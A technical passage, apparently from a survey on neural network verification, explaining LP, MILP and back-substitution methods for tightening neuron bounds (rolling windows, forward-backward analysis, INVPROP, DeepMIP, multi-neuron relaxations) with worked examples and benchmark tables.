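The proven bound is also valid if the solver runs out of time. Tjeng and colleagues point this out to correct an earlier paper, which had asserted that a MILP was useless for bounds unless it ran to completion. In the example with y7 and y8, the solver would return 3 if interrupted after its first branching and 2 if interrupted after its second.

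An LP solver may improve the objective by moving through points that satisfy the constraints. If it stops early while maximizing, its current value may be below the true maximum and so not a valid upper bound. Salman and colleagues note that solving the dual problem avoids this. The dual searches over weights on the constraints, and every permitted set of weights gives a valid bound.

Verifiers can also reuse work between LPs by warm-starting the simplex method. The LPs for neurons in one layer have almost the same constraints and differ mainly in their objectives, so simplex can start each one from the final tableau of the previous one. This usually takes fewer pivots than starting from scratch.

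A verifier can also solve the programs for neurons in the same layer in parallel, since none depends on another's result. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The verifier must still process the layers in order, so a deep network with narrow layers benefits less than a shallow one with wide layers.

### Windows of layers

Leaving out part of the network also makes a program smaller. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a verifier can cut the network at any layer and treat the values there as independent variables within their known intervals. The resulting bounds are valid but may be looser. If the cut comes just before the target neuron, the program reduces to interval propagation. In the running example, a program for z that starts at y1 and y2 gives an upper bound of 1.2, while one that starts at x gives 1.

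The verifier can also choose which ReLUs to encode exactly. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* describes several options between the LP and the complete MILP. One encodes the ReLUs in all preceding layers exactly and drops the later layers. Another keeps the later layers but relaxes their ReLUs, which can help only if something is known about the output.

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) combines exact encodings with a moving window. With a window of two layers, the MILP for a neuron in layer 3 includes the weights and ReLUs between layers 1 and 3 and starts from the intervals already computed for the outputs of layer 1. The window then moves forward by one layer. Each MILP stays about the same size however deep the network is, but leaves out any dependence between neurons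 that arises before the window.

They tested this on a benchmark of digit classifiers with 256 neurons per hidden layer, using windows of two to five layers. The solver had 30 seconds for each program and stopped as soon as it fixed the neuron's phase. After computing the bounds, they gave the whole verification query to Gurobi as a MILP, with a total limit of 20 minutes. The results cover 85 queries.

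| Method for bounds | Unfixed neurons | Average width of bounds | Queries solved | Time for bounds (s) | Time for final MILP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 3.5 | 708.6 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96.2 | 62 | 3.5 | 345.9 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 53.5 | 61 | 4.9 | 340.7 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 121.2 | 81.1 |
| MILPs over a window | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

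Solving a MILP for each neuron left about a third as many neurons unfixed as CROWN did, and it saved more time in the final search than it took. According to Zhao and colleagues, α-CROWN can match but not beat the LP limit, so a further reduction of this size requires accounting for the binary variables.

The windowed programs gave slightly narrower bounds than the complete ones, even though they use less information. This is probably because the 30-second limit stops large programs further from their optimum. With unlimited time, the complete programs' bounds would be at least as narrow. The complete programs' bounds did, however, give a much tighter LP relaxation of the final MILP.

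The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they use, which the times in the table don't show. Zhao and colleagues requested 512 processor threads to run the programs for a layer in parallel, and ninety seconds on 512 threads is up to 13 hours of single-thread work. They found that methods that needed less computation solved more queries when the time limit was short. Solving the programs mainly helps with hard queries, including one that the window method solved in under five minutes and that no verifier in the VNN-COMP competition had solved.

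Choosing the window's length takes some care. On that same query, a window of two layers fixed no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three fixed almost as many as the complete programs did.

Depth is an even greater problem for neural networks that control a physical system. To prove a property over several time steps, a verifier needs a copy of the network for each step. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, argue that tight bounds are particularly important here because the bounds from one step carry over into the next.

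### The modes in Marabou

For LP-based and MILP-based tightening, a component of Marabou 2.0 can encode each ReLU either exactly or with a relaxation, and passes the resulting program to Gurobi. According to Wu and colleagues, these two modes, along with forward-backward analysis and iterative propagation, require an external LP solver, even though Marabou has its own simplex engine.

According to Marabou's documentation, using Gurobi with the tool requires a Gurobi license, which is free for academics, and compiling Marabou with Gurobi support. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists Marabou itself as needing no license. Without Gurobi, Marabou can still give complete answers, but its network-level analysis is limited to interval propagation, symbolic bounds and DeepPoly.

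Solving the per-neuron programs again at every search state is slow. If each LP took a hundredth of a second, solving all 510 for an ACAS Xu network would take about five seconds per state, compared with milliseconds for DeepPoly.

Marabou can also skip some LPs by evaluating the network on specific inputs. If one allowed input makes a neuron's pre-activation positive, no valid upper bound can be 0 or lower, so an LP can't prove the neuron inactive. If another allowed input makes it negative, an LP can't prove the neuron always active either. An LP could still tighten the neuron's bounds but not fix its phase.

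Iterative propagation, the preprocessing loop that tries one phase of each unfixed ReLU, only checks whether b can be positive (or negative), whereas a MILP finds the largest value of b. Iterative propagation needs one solver call per neuron in each pass instead of two, but it doesn't produce a tighter bound when both phases are possible.

In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu and colleagues test the phase that covers the smaller part of the neuron's range, because it is more likely to be impossible and easy to refute. In the running example with the query z ≥ 0.9, neuron 2 has bounds of −1 and 0.2, so the solver tries the active phase. That phase requires x ≤ 0, which limits z to at most 0.2 and contradicts the query, so the solver can fix neuron 2 as inactive. The layer-by-layer LPs could not do this, because they leave out the output constraint, and without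 it b2 can reach 0.2.

The measured benefit was small. Wu and colleagues also tested iterative propagation without their heuristic for choosing which phase to search first. The figures below give the number of queries solved within an hour on eight processor cores.

| Benchmark | UNSAT, without | UNSAT, with | SAT, without | SAT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 130 | 130 | 45 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 147 | 149 | 34 | 34 |
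| Handwritten digits | 181 | 184 | 22 | 20 |
| Total | 458 | 463 | 101 | 99 |

The procedure helped slightly on UNSAT queries but not on SAT ones. This makes sense because proving UNSAT requires ruling out every combination of phases, and each fixed neuron removes half of the remaining combinations. Proving SAT requires only one satisfying input, which the solver may find before the preprocessing would have finished. On ACAS Xu, iterative propagation solved no additional queries and increased the total time for SAT queries by 72%, from 4,884 to 8,419 seconds.

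## Working backward from the output constraint

The LPs in the previous section bound each neuron over all allowed inputs, but a verifier only needs to search for inputs that produce a bad output. Adding the constraints that define a bad output to these LPs may make the bounds on hidden neurons much tighter. If a neuron's lower bound then exceeds its upper bound, no allowed input produces a bad output, and the property holds.

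Single tableau rows can already carry an output constraint backward, as earlier sections showed. The methods below do this with many constraints at once.

### Bounds that hold for one query

In the running example with the query z ≥ 0.9, the counterexamples are the inputs from 0.9 to 1. If the verifier assumes z ≥ 0.9, it can therefore deduce b2 ≤ −0.9, which makes neuron 2 inactive. This bound holds only for the counterexamples, since b2 can be as high as 0.2 over all allowed inputs.

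Reusing such a bound for another query can give a wrong answer. Suppose the next query is whether z can be at most 0.1. The correct answer is SAT, since x = 0 gives z = 0. But a verifier that kept b2 ≤ −0.9 would derive that x and z are both at least 0.9 and return UNSAT.

Bounds derived from the output constraint can be safely reused if the new query only adds constraints, such as a narrower input range, a higher threshold on z or a case split. Bounds from a forward pass that ignores the output constraint remain valid for every query on the same input range. A verifier that answers several queries about one network should therefore store the two sets of bounds separately.

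If the query is UNSAT, there are no counterexamples, so any bound is valid under the assumption of a bad output. The intervals can then look impossible for the network, which is often how the contradiction shows up.

A single set of linear inequalities, which must all hold, also needs to describe the bad outputs. A robustness property for a digit classifier fails if any of the nine wrong digits gets the highest score, so there are nine sets, each with its own bounds. The verifier can run the backward analysis once for each set. It can also combine the nine results for a neuron into the smallest interval that covers them all, which is valid for the whole query but looser.

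### The forward-backward algorithm

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, alternate between forward and backward passes. They developed the method, now an option in Marabou, for networks with more than 100 layers, where the errors of a forward pass have many layers in which to grow. Each layer has a set of forward bounds and a set of backward bounds, and the backward bounds start out infinite. The algorithm works as follows:

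1. Run DeepPoly from the inputs to the outputs to get forward bounds for every layer.
2. Add the inequalities for a bad output to the bounds on the output layer. If they contradict each other, the property holds.
3. Move back through the layers. For each neuron, solve two LPs to find the smallest and largest values it can take if the output is bad.
4. Intersect the results with the bounds the layer already has. If any interval becomes empty, the property holds.
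5. Run another forward pass. To bound a layer, propagate the previous layer's forward bounds and its backward bounds separately, then intersect the two results.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a round fixes no more phases.
7. If the query is still undecided, give it to a MILP solver along with all the bounds.

The LPs in step 3 contain the variables of the neuron's layer and every later layer. Their constraints are the equations between those layers, a linear relaxation of each activation, the forward bounds and the inequalities for a bad output. Wu and colleagues treat pre-activations and post-activations as separate layers, so a single ReLU can require four LPs. The verifier can save time by refining only some neurons. If the network has skip connections, the verifier must first process every layer that uses the current layer's output.

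The stopping rule in step 6 usually ends the algorithm within six rounds. The rule doesn't count narrower intervals alone as progress, so the bounds may still be improving when the algorithm stops. Each round gives bounds at least as tight as the last, but the bounds are not guaranteed to stop changing, however many rounds are run.

The method is sound because no interval can become empty if some allowed input gives a bad output. The neuron values for that input lie within the forward bounds, because DeepPoly is sound. They also satisfy every constraint in the LPs, so they lie between each LP's minimum and maximum. Intersecting these intervals therefore never removes those values.

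Unlike the LPs in the previous section, these include the layers after a neuron instead of the layers before it. Earlier layers affect them only through numerical bounds, which can lose information. In the running example with z ≥ 0.9, the LPs for y1 and y2 give y1 ≥ 0.7, and those for b1 and b2 give b1 ≥ 0.64, so neuron 1 is active. But b2 can still reach 0.2, because these LPs leave out the equations b1 = x and b2 = −x. The next forward pass doesn't help, since the algorithm never tightens the input bounds. The algorithm therefore fixes neuron 1 but not neuron 2.

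### A proof without case splits

Wu and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers. It uses the Leaky ReLU, which outputs b if b is positive and 0.1b if it is negative. The outputs x10 and x11 are scores for two tasks, and the property is that x11 is always greater than x10. With x8 and x9 as the post-activations in the last hidden layer, the outputs are:

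- x10 = −x8 − x9
- x11 = x8 + 2x9 + 2

The forward pass gives x10 ≤ 1 and x11 ≥ −2, which does not rule out a bad output. The backward pass then proves the property:

1. A bad output has x10 ≥ x11. So x11 is at most 1, and x10 is at least −2.
2. The equation for x11 now requires x8 + 2x9 ≤ −1. The forward pass gave x8 ≥ −0.45, so x9 ≤ −0.275. (The published LP has −0.045 instead of −0.45, but the result requires −0.45.)
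3. Since x9 is negative, its neuron is inactive and x9 is exactly 0.1 times its pre-activation x7. The forward bound x9 ≥ −0.3 puts x7 between −3 and −2.75.
4. Further LPs show that x4, a post-activation in the first hidden layer, must lie between −7.5 and −1.5.
5. The forward pass showed that x4 lies between −0.1 and 1. These intervals do not overlap, so there is no counterexample.

The proof could have ended at the last hidden layer. Substituting the two equations into x10 ≥ x11 gives 2x8 + 3x9 ≤ −2, but x8 ≥ −0.45 and x9 ≥ −0.3 make the left side at least −1.8, a contradiction. This contradiction does not arise in the published LP because the LP contains only the bounds on x10 and x11 that follow from the comparison, not the comparison itself, which the general algorithm adds.

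Leaky ReLUs are well suited to backward reasoning. If the slope for negative inputs is 0.1 and the output is known to lie between −0.3 and −0.275, the input must lie between −3 and −2.75. The output of an ordinary inactive ReLU gives no such lower bound on its input.

### Results on a job scheduler and digit classifiers

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the job-scheduling network Decima, which scores each task that is ready to run and schedules the highest-scoring one. They checked whether users could get their jobs scheduled earlier by overstating the work involved. In each query, one user could multiply the stated duration and number of tasks by up to 20, and an output was bad if it scheduled that user's job next.

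The test set had 298 queries, chosen to be difficult. The median number of activations was 5,845 for 5 jobs and 10,997 for 10 jobs. Each network had 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activations separately. The baseline ran one DeepPoly pass and then sent the query to Gurobi as a MILP. This is equivalent to the best complete configuration of ERAN, a verifier built around DeepPoly. The other two versions added backward analysis before calling Gurobi. Each query ran on 32 threads with a one-hour limit. The table gives the number of queries solved and, in brackets, the total time for those queries.

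| Queries | Forward pass only | One backward pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs (66) | 26 (32,742 s) | 46 (31,147 s) | 49 (38,080 s) |
| 10 jobs (232) | 207 (45,662 s) | 224 (46,201 s) | 226 (73,295 s) |

Most of the improvement came from one backward pass. On the 5-job queries, it raised the number solved by 77% and slightly reduced the total time. Repeating the passes solved only five more queries overall and raised the average time per solved 10-job query from 206 to 324 seconds. The forward pass alone was faster on easy queries, but backward analysis helped on those that took more than about 100 seconds. With a two-hour limit, one backward pass solved one of the 23 queries that were still unsolved, and repeated passes solved four.

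The verifier proved the property in most cases but found about 20 counterexamples, so users can sometimes gain under Decima by overstating their work.

A second experiment left out the MILP solver to measure what the bounds alone could prove. For Decima, the largest allowed overstatement fell from 20 times to 8 times. Wu and colleagues added two digit classifiers with 100 neurons per hidden layer and tested whether changing each pixel by up to 0.02 could change the predicted digit.

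| Queries | Forward pass only | One backward pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decima, 5 jobs (66) | 0 | 22 (259 s) | 25 (440 s) |
| Decima, 10 jobs (232) | 0 | 83 (3,195 s) | 94 (4,815 s) |
| Digits, 5 hidden layers (100) | 31 (29 s) | 52 (72 s) | 56 (135 s) |
| Digits, 8 hidden layers (100) | 24 (37 s) | 43 (100 s) | 46 (175 s) |

On the digit classifiers, repeated passes proved 102 properties and the forward pass proved 55, which suggests the method is useful beyond schedulers. But all the networks, including the digit classifiers, used Leaky ReLUs, so the gains on ordinary ReLU networks may be smaller. The baseline also used DeepPoly with its fixed slopes. The experiments did not include α-CROWN or the layer-by-layer LPs of the previous section, either of which would have been a stronger baseline.

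The scheduling queries also have several possible bad outputs, because the dishonest user may have several tasks ready to run. Decima calculates all the scores with the same final subnetwork, so Wu and colleagues can replace that subnetwork's inputs for several tasks with one interval that covers them all, and prove the property for those tasks together. If that fails, they remove one task from the group and check it separately. On 66 of the 10-job queries with at least four such tasks, this solved the same number of queries in about half the time.

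### Output constraints without an LP solver

Solving several LPs for every neuron is slow in a large network. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method that avoids the LP solver. INVPROP is mainly meant to enclose a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, but it can also bound hidden neurons.

INVPROP starts from an LP that covers the whole network, including the output constraint and a triangle relaxation for each unfixed ReLU. It multiplies the output constraint by an adjustable weight γ ≥ 0 and adds it to the quantity being minimized, rather than solving the LP. Back-substitution can then bound the resulting function of the network's output.

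In the running example with z ≥ 0.9, the output constraint is 0.9 − z ≤ 0. To find a lower bound on x, the verifier minimizes

x + γ(0.9 − z)

For every counterexample, the added term is 0 or negative, so this expression is at most x, and any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on x. Back-substitution gives z ≤ (0.8x + 0.4)/1.2, and substituting this bound leaves an expression in x alone. The verifier can find the minimum of that expression over the allowed range from −0.2 to 1.

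| γ | Lower bound on x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.8 |

With γ = 0, the output constraint has no effect and the bound is the original one. The best value, γ = 1.5, gives x ≥ 0.85, the same bound that the LP would give. INVPROP searches for this value by gradient ascent. At the same time, it optimizes the slopes α of the lower ReLU lines, as α-CROWN does. Every γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point.

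The bound x ≥ 0.85 fixes both neurons, since b1 = x is positive and b2 = −x is negative. In the next round, both ReLUs are exactly linear, so z equals x and γ = 1 gives x ≥ 0.9. For the original query z ≥ 1.1, γ = 1.5 gives x ≥ 1.15 in the first round. This contradicts x ≤ 1, so the query is UNSAT.

This example also shows why INVPROP needs several rounds. One pass is enough for a forward analysis, but an output constraint makes a neuron's bounds depend on the relaxations in later layers too. INVPROP starts with a fast forward analysis, then tightens the bounds layer by layer from the last hidden layer back to the inputs, and repeats this backward pass while the bounds improve. It can bound all the neurons in a layer in parallel on a graphics processor.

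Kotha and colleagues measured the effect of these rounds on a small network that controls a moving object. The task was to enclose all the states from which the object would hit an obstacle ten steps later. Repeated tightening reduced the total width of the intervals in the second hidden layer by a factor of about 100, and the volume of the enclosure by a factor of about 10,000. The final enclosure was 1.46 times as large as the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. An earlier LP-based method, which did not use the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, took 43 seconds to compute an enclosure about 4,000 times as large as the true set.

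The gains were much smaller when Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to the verifier α-β-CROWN. They tested four networks that classify digits, using 50 images for each network and a limit of five minutes per image. DeepSRGR is an older method that also uses the output constraint but solves LPs. Its figures come from an earlier paper that reported no time limit.

| Network | DeepSRGR | α-β-CROWN | α-β-CROWN with INVPROP |
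|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 31 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

The table gives the number of images proved safe and the average time. INVPROP raised the total from 149 to 154. α-β-CROWN can already split neurons into phases and use those splits in its bounds, so better starting bounds may help it less than they would help a single-pass verifier.

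The method also worked on an object detector with 167,000 neurons, whose bad outputs form a single set of inequalities. Kotha and colleagues set aside the 348 queries that were easy without tightening any hidden layers. Of the other 116, α-β-CROWN solved 48, and INVPROP added six more. They applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers, because the time to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth. They suggest this restriction for deep networks in general.

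A MILP can give tighter results than INVPROP in a single run, but splitting the input region can make up the difference. In a test with a small classifier of two-dimensional points, an enclosure based on MILPs was 1.47 times as large as the true set and took 1,562 seconds, while INVPROP's was 4.39 times as large and took 4 seconds. With the input region split into four parts, INVPROP's enclosures were together 1.14 times as large as the true set and took 12 seconds. The true set was not convex, so four separate enclosures could fit it better than a single convex one.

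INVPROP's weighted sums can also include constraints that link several ReLUs, which the next section covers.

### Contracting intervals layer by layer

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, use a backward pass that is closer to the row rules in a simplex solver. Their networks have Bernstein polynomials as activations instead of ReLUs. The coefficients of such a polynomial directly give a lower and an upper bound on its values over an interval. The backward pass has five steps:

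1. Solve each output inequality for each post-activation in the last hidden layer, using the current intervals for the other terms.
2. Intersect the intervals that the different inequalities give for the same neuron.
3. If the activation only rises or only falls over the neuron's current interval, work out which pre-activations can produce the remaining outputs. Otherwise, keep the old pre-activation interval.
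4. Do the same for the layer before, and continue back to the inputs.
5. Use back-substitution to bound the output by a linear expression in the inputs, and combine this with the output constraint to narrow the inputs further.

Step 1 is the row rule from an earlier section. In step 3, the verifier finds the new ends of the interval by bisection, halving the search range 60 times. It keeps the outer end of the final range, so it cannot cut off a valid value. In the running example, step 5 derives x ≥ 0.85 from z ≥ 0.9 and z ≤ (0.8x + 0.4)/1.2.

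BernBRS alternates this pass with forward passes and then splits the regions that remain undecided. Albool and Shoukry tested it on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. It had to enclose the part of a small box around an image where the score for the correct label stayed above a threshold. That part was about half the box. A baseline with CROWN relaxations and input splitting, given about the same amount of time, could not exclude any of the box in 105 of 108 runs.

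On average, the true set made up between 51% and 90% of the BernBRS enclosure, depending on the network. The low end came from wide, deep networks and is hardly better than returning the whole box. The test covers the whole method, including the splitting, so it does not show how much the backward pass contributed. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP because INVPROP's published version does not support Bernstein activations.

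### What tableau rows already give a simplex solver

On the running example with z ≥ 0.9, the ordinary row rules of a simplex solver compare well with the LPs and INVPROP.

| Method | After one round | After further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Single rows and ReLU rules | x ≥ 0.7, both neurons fixed | x ≥ 0.9 |
| Forward-backward LPs | b1 ≥ 0.64, neuron 1 fixed | b1 ≥ 0.7, neuron 2 unfixed |
| INVPROP | x ≥ 0.85, both neurons fixed | x ≥ 0.9 |

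The row rules do better than the forward-backward LPs here because they continue back to the input and then propagate forward again through b2 = −x. In the last hidden layer, an LP with only one output inequality gives the same bounds as the row rule because it has no other constraint to combine with that inequality.

Another small network, from Kotha and colleagues, shows the limits of deriving bounds from single rows. Its input x lies between −2 and 2, and its hidden neurons have pre-activations x and x + 1. Its output is the sum of their post-activations, which the query requires to lie between 1 and 1.02. They show that considering only the layers before the ReLUs bounds the first pre-activation between −2 and 2, while considering only the layers after them gives just an upper bound of 1.02. Using all the constraints together gives the exact range, from 0 to 0.01.

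The row and ReLU rules get close to this with simple arithmetic:

1. Neither post-activation can be negative, so each is at most 1.02.
2. The second pre-activation, x + 1, is therefore at most 1.02, which gives x ≤ 0.02.
3. The first post-activation is now at most 0.02, so the second must be at least 0.98.
4. This gives x ≥ −0.02.

After that, the rules can't tighten the interval beyond [−0.02, 0.02]. Solving an LP over the whole network with these bounds narrows it to about [−0.0067, 0.01]. More LPs bring the lower bound closer to 0 but never to 0, so the first neuron stays unfixed until the solver splits on it.

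Single rows give much weaker bounds in wide layers. The LPs and INVPROP can do better there because they combine many constraints before computing a bound.

A pivoted row can have the same effect, provided the tableau includes the right constraints. Suppose the solver adds the upper sides of the two triangles in the running example as equations, with slack variables s1 and s2 that cannot be negative. Pivoting can then produce the row

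x = 1.5z − 0.5 + 1.5s1 + 1.5s2

With z ≥ 0.9, the row rule gives x ≥ 0.85 in one step. The coefficient of z is 1.5, the same value INVPROP finds for γ by gradient ascent. Simplex would reach this row if it minimized x, but a solver that only searches for values satisfying the constraints may never produce it.

The methods require very different amounts of computation. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 weights, a backward pass through the original equations takes roughly 100,000 operations. A single INVPROP step for both bounds of all 300 hidden neurons takes about 7.8 million multiplications, because each bound needs its own pass from the output to the input. Gradient ascent repeats this step many times. The forward-backward algorithm may have to solve 1,200 LPs for one backward pass. A simplex-based verifier can therefore use the row rules at every search state but may have to limit the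 other two methods to the root or the layers nearest the output.

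## Tightening several ReLUs together

The methods described so far relax each unfixed ReLU separately. But a pre-activation is usually a weighted sum of several ReLU outputs, and adding the best upper line for each output doesn't always give the best upper line for the sum.

### How the errors add up

The earlier sum y7 + y8, with b7 = s + t and b8 = s − t for inputs s and t between −1 and 1, shows how this happens. Both b7 and b8 range from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are 0.5b7 + 1 and 0.5b8 + 1. Each line touches its ReLU only at the two ends of that range. The line for y7 is therefore exact only at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input square, and the line for y8 only at the other two corners.

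| Input (s, t) | Error of the line for y7 | Error of the line for y8 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In general, the total error is 2 − max(|s|, |t|), so it is never below 1. The combined line from back-substitution, s + 2, can therefore be lowered to s + 1. This reduces its maximum from 3, which the LP also gave, to the exact value of 2.

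This problem does not occur in the running example. The upper lines for y1 and y2 both touch their ReLUs at x = −0.2 and x = 1, so the total error is 0 at those inputs and back-substitution gave the exact bound z ≤ 1.

The loss can also be described by the impossible pairs (b7, b8) that the relaxation has to cover. The separate intervals allow every pair in a square, including b7 = b8 = 2, which would require s = 2. The pairs that can occur satisfy |b7| + |b8| ≤ 2 and fill only half of the square. The excess can grow with the number of neurons. For example, the box around an n-dimensional ball has √n times the ball's radius, as Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*.

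### DeepMIP: subtracting the smallest error

Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, correct this error during back-substitution. Their method, DeepMIP, adds a calculation each time it replaces a layer of ReLUs with lines. For an upper bound, it works as follows:

1. Replace each ReLU output in the current expression with its upper or lower line, as usual.
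2. Write the total error as the new expression minus the old one.
3. Use a MILP solver to find the smallest value this error can take, given the known ranges of the values in the layer before.
4. Subtract that value from the bound and continue to the layer before.

The result is valid because the old expression equals the new one minus the error, so its maximum can't exceed the new expression's maximum minus the error's minimum. Ordinary back-substitution is the special case that always takes the minimum error to be 0.

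Zelazny and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that contains the sum above. It has a third input g between −1 and 1, with b9 = g, and a second hidden layer:

- b10 = y7 + y8
- b11 = −y7 + y8 + y9
- b12 = −y7 + y8 − y9

The output is y10 + y11 + y12. Ordinary back-substitution gives the ranges [0, 3], [−2, 3] and [−3, 2] for the three pre-activations. Neuron 10 is always active, so y10 = b10, and the upper lines for the other two are 0.6(b11 + 2) and 0.4(b12 + 3). Inserting the definitions gives

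output ≤ 2y8 + 0.2y9 + 2.4

Since y8 is at most 2 and y9 is at most 1, the output is at most 6.6. The solver finds that the total error in this step is at least 0.4, which lowers the bound to 6.2. (The published calculation gives 6 because of an arithmetic mistake.) The true maximum is 6. The bound is 0.2 too high because the solver treats the expression and its error separately, and the expression is largest at y9 = 1 while the error is smallest at y9 = 0.

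Each of these programs contains only one layer of ReLUs, so it is usually much easier to solve than a MILP covering all the earlier layers. But the number of programs per bound grows with the neuron's depth, and a deep network has many neurons far from the input.

Zelazny and colleagues therefore tested a reduced version named MiniMIP, which solves only the last program in the series. By that point, the expression contains only ReLUs from the first hidden layer, and the solver can maximize it directly over the inputs. Each bound then needs one program, however deep the neuron is. In the example, MiniMIP lowers the upper bound on b10 from 3 to the exact value of 2. The output bound stays at 6.6, because MiniMIP doesn't correct the error of 0.4 that arose in the second hidden layer.

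### Results for MiniMIP

The test used four digit classifiers and the first 1,000 images of a standard test set. For each correctly classified image, the verifier tried to prove that no small perturbation could change the predicted digit. The comparison included α-CROWN and PRIMA, a verifier that uses constraints linking several ReLUs. The table gives the number of images proved safe, with the average time per image in brackets.

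| Network | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 207 (38 s) | 504 (123 s) | 581 (302 s) |
| 9 × 100 | 223 (88 s) | 427 (252 s) | 463 (452 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 349 (93 s) | 652 (222 s) | 709 (801 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 308 (257 s) | 600 (462 s) | 625 (1,121 s) |
| Total solved | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

MiniMIP solved more than twice as many queries as α-CROWN. Zelazny and colleagues built it on their own implementation of α-CROWN, so the extra 1,291 queries come from the added programs. The sum of MiniMIP's four average times was about 5.6 times that of α-CROWN and 2.5 times that of PRIMA.

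MiniMIP's lead over PRIMA is 195 images. It is smaller on the deeper networks and may depend on how PRIMA was run. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) report proving 510, 428, 690 and 624 images safe on the same four networks, or 2,252 in total. By those figures, MiniMIP's lead falls to 126 images overall and to a single image on the 9 × 200 network. Müller and colleagues also calculate that no method could prove more than 3,474 of the images safe, so all three methods leave undecided over 1,000 images that might be provable.

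The MiniMIP program was a Python prototype that ran on ordinary processors. It didn't include a search, so the test doesn't show how many case splits the tighter bounds would save in a complete verifier.

### Constraints that link several ReLUs

DeepMIP keeps one line per ReLU and corrects their sum. A verifier can instead add constraints that contain several ReLUs. In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) present k-ReLU, which computes the tightest linear constraints on groups of k neurons from bounds on their pre-activations and on sums and differences of these. For the pair above, it finds

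2y7 + 2y8 − b7 − b8 ≤ 2

For a ReLU, 2y − b equals |b|, so this constraint means that |b7| + |b8| is at most 2. Since b7 + b8 = 2s, it also implies y7 + y8 ≤ s + 1, the corrected bound from before.

The gain can be large in deep networks. On a 9 × 200 digit classifier, the box that encloses all possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 · 10¹⁴ when the ReLUs were relaxed separately, 5.1 · 10⁷ when they were relaxed in pairs and 3.0 · 10⁵ when they were relaxed in groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so the output ranges were on average about five times narrower with pairs than with separate relaxations, and about eight times narrower with groups of three.

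Computing these constraints exactly is slow because a group of k neurons has up to 2^k combinations of phases. PRIMA approximates the constraints, which makes it fast enough to cover many overlapping groups. For groups of three, the approximation was about 200 times as fast as the exact computation on one of the test networks.

### Partial multi-neuron relaxation in Marabou

Shmuel and Katz add joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. Their method, partial multi-neuron relaxation, is part of a modified version of Marabou. Each round runs DeepPoly and then four more steps.

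Shmuel and Katz choose neurons for joint constraints by adapting a branching heuristic. Branching heuristics select neurons whose relaxation loses a lot of precision, so that the solver can split on them. For each phase of an unfixed neuron, the verifier derives linear bounds on the network's output that hold in that phase. It then combines these bounds over the phases and scores the neuron by the average width of the resulting output range. The verifier picks the layer with the highest total score and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.

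**Generating the constraints.** For neurons i and j, each constraint has the form

±(y_i − w_i b_i) ± (y_j − w_j b_j) ≤ c

where w_i and w_j are the slopes of the lines that DeepPoly uses for those neurons. Only c remains to be calculated. With d neurons, there are 3^d − 2d − 1 ways to choose the signs if a constraint may leave out some of the neurons but must contain at least two. This gives 4 hyperplanes for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the method stops at three. Using the slopes of both the upper and the lower lines doubles these numbers.

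**Tightening over the phases.** The verifier first calculates c with the neurons unfixed, then again for each combination of their phases. For b7 and b8, with slopes of 0.5 and two plus signs, the separate triangles give c = 2. The phase combinations give a tighter value:

| Neuron 7 | Neuron 8 | Left side of the constraint | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0.5b7 + 0.5b8 = s | 1 |
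| active | inactive | 0.5b7 − 0.5b8 = t | 1 |
| inactive | active | −0.5b7 + 0.5b8 = −t | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | −0.5b7 − 0.5b8 = −s | 1 |

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so the loosest of the four values is valid for all inputs. The result, c = 1, gives the k-ReLU constraint divided by 2. In a deeper network, the left side isn't such a simple function of the inputs, and the verifier bounds it with a generalized version of INVPROP. Each hyperplane takes five of these calculations for two neurons and nine for three, so 20 hyperplanes over three neurons take 180.

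In a final LP pass, the verifier adds the joint constraints to a version of the forward-backward LPs and tightens the numeric bounds of individual neurons. For the earlier neuron with pre-activation y7 + y8 − 2.5, the joint constraint lowers the LP's upper bound from 0.5 to −0.5, which proves the neuron inactive.

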